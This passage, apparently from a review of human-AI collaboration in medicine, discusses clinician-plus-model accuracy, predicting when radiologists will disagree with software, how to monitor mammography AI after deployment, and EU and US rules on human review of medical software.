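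The combined model's improvement is also weak evidence that clinicians have private information. The simulated estimate is a formula applied to facts the model already had, so it can't contain anything a clinician noticed at the bedside. Adding it may have helped because it combines six measurements into a weighted sum, which models built from decision trees represent poorly. The test set contained only about 384 patients, so some of the improvement could also be chance. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison leaves out clinicians' unrecorded knowledge. For example, a physician who learned that a patient couldn't afford the drugs that prevent organ rejection would have no way to enter that into this model.

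The financial projections are weaker still. In an earlier version of the study, Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues (2022) estimated that the combined model could reduce readmissions by 26.4% and save the hospital up to $770,000 a year, but nobody had used it to treat patients. In the survey, clinicians said in 40% of cases that they would do nothing differently if they knew a patient was at high risk.

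### When combining people and software helps

People often can't discount a poor estimate the way a formula can. The transplant clinicians also saw the ordinary model's predictions and could revise their own. Their AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.61, still far below the model's. Transplant specialists improved from 0.65 to 0.88, while endocrinologists, about two-thirds of the group, hardly improved. Only about 12 transplant specialists took part, so their result may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that knowing the field helps a clinician recognise good advice.

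*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Compared with the better of the two alone, combinations tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating content such as text or images.

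Later medical evidence doesn't clearly contradict this. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone did at least as well as physicians who had its help. *Augmentation or erosion* finds the strongest evidence for AI assistance in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested it in randomised trials. But the MASAI breast-screening trial compared radiologists with and without software, and had no group in which software read the mammograms alone. It therefore can't show whether the combination did better than both radiologists alone and software alone.

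### Predicting disagreement

Disagreement between a physician and a model may reveal an error by either, so a hospital could try to predict when they will disagree. Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023), in *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, designed a system to do this for software that was already helping radiologists read chest X-rays. Additional models predict whether the radiologist will disagree with the software, how much the finding matters clinically, and how good the software's prediction is. These predictions determine how the system presents the result.

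Radiologists disagreed with the software 6.5% of the time on average. Sanchez and colleagues estimate from past records that their system would reduce clinicians' workload by 4.8%, even if 5% of disagreements about urgent findings received a second reading. They did not try the system in practice.

They make this conditional on the system producing fewer false predictions of disagreement, which is hard when disagreement is rare. Suppose the system catches 80% of disagreements and wrongly flags 20% of the other cases. It would flag about 24% of all cases, and radiologists would disagree with the software in only 22% of those. Even a correct prediction of disagreement doesn't show whether the radiologist or the software is wrong. If radiologists often overlook a certain kind of fracture, the system will learn to predict disagreement in those cases, and hiding the software's finding would remove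 the only warning the radiologists had.

### What to monitor after launch

Hospitals need to keep checking how they divide cases between software and physicians, because the patients, the software and the physicians can all change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography software at 12 British sites, where it scored 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care. The scores were distributed differently than in earlier tests, so the researchers had to reset the threshold. If the software had been deciding cases, it would have sent the wrong number of women for further tests until someone noticed the problem.

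The simplest figure to watch is the share of cases in each category. A sudden rise in top scores, "normal" labels or COMPOSER's "indeterminate" hours can reveal a new scanner or a change in the patients within days, before any outcomes are known. But if patients with the same scores have become sicker, only their outcomes can show it.

Software updates can have the same effect as a change in patients. PRAIM's software had ten updates in 20 months, three of which changed the underlying models. In the comparison of versions 1.7 and 2.1, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better with interval cancers. A programme that assigns second readers by score should therefore run a new version alongside the old one before switching, to see how many mammograms would move between single and double reading.

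The most serious errors take the longest to appear. At MASAI's rate, a site that screened 20,000 women a year would have about 31 interval cancers, but chance alone could move that number between about 20 and 42. A change that raised the true rate by a quarter could therefore go unnoticed for years. To detect such a change sooner, sites would have to pool their results, and they could ask radiologists to read a random sample of the mammograms that the software had decided on its own.

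Hospitals should monitor physicians' behaviour too, recording how often they reject alerts, how long they spend on each category, and what happens to the patients afterwards. The PRAIM researchers had not expected radiologists to switch programs according to the label, and learned of it by talking to users. Hospitals should also check results for separate groups. A high CoDE-ACS score was correct for 78.5% of men but 67.5% of women, and for 61.5% of patients in an American group where heart attacks were less common.

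### Human review in US and European law

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general rule that a physician must review every result from medical software. The EU's AI Act classes many AI medical devices as high-risk. When its duties for high-risk systems take effect, developers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them, guard against automation bias and reject their output, and hospitals will have to assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The EU's data-protection regulation also restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images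 does not qualify, so the Food and Drug Administration regulates it as a device. Other rules can be stricter, such as the German screening programme's requirement that two radiologists read each mammogram. The programme would have to change this requirement before software could settle the "normal" mammograms.
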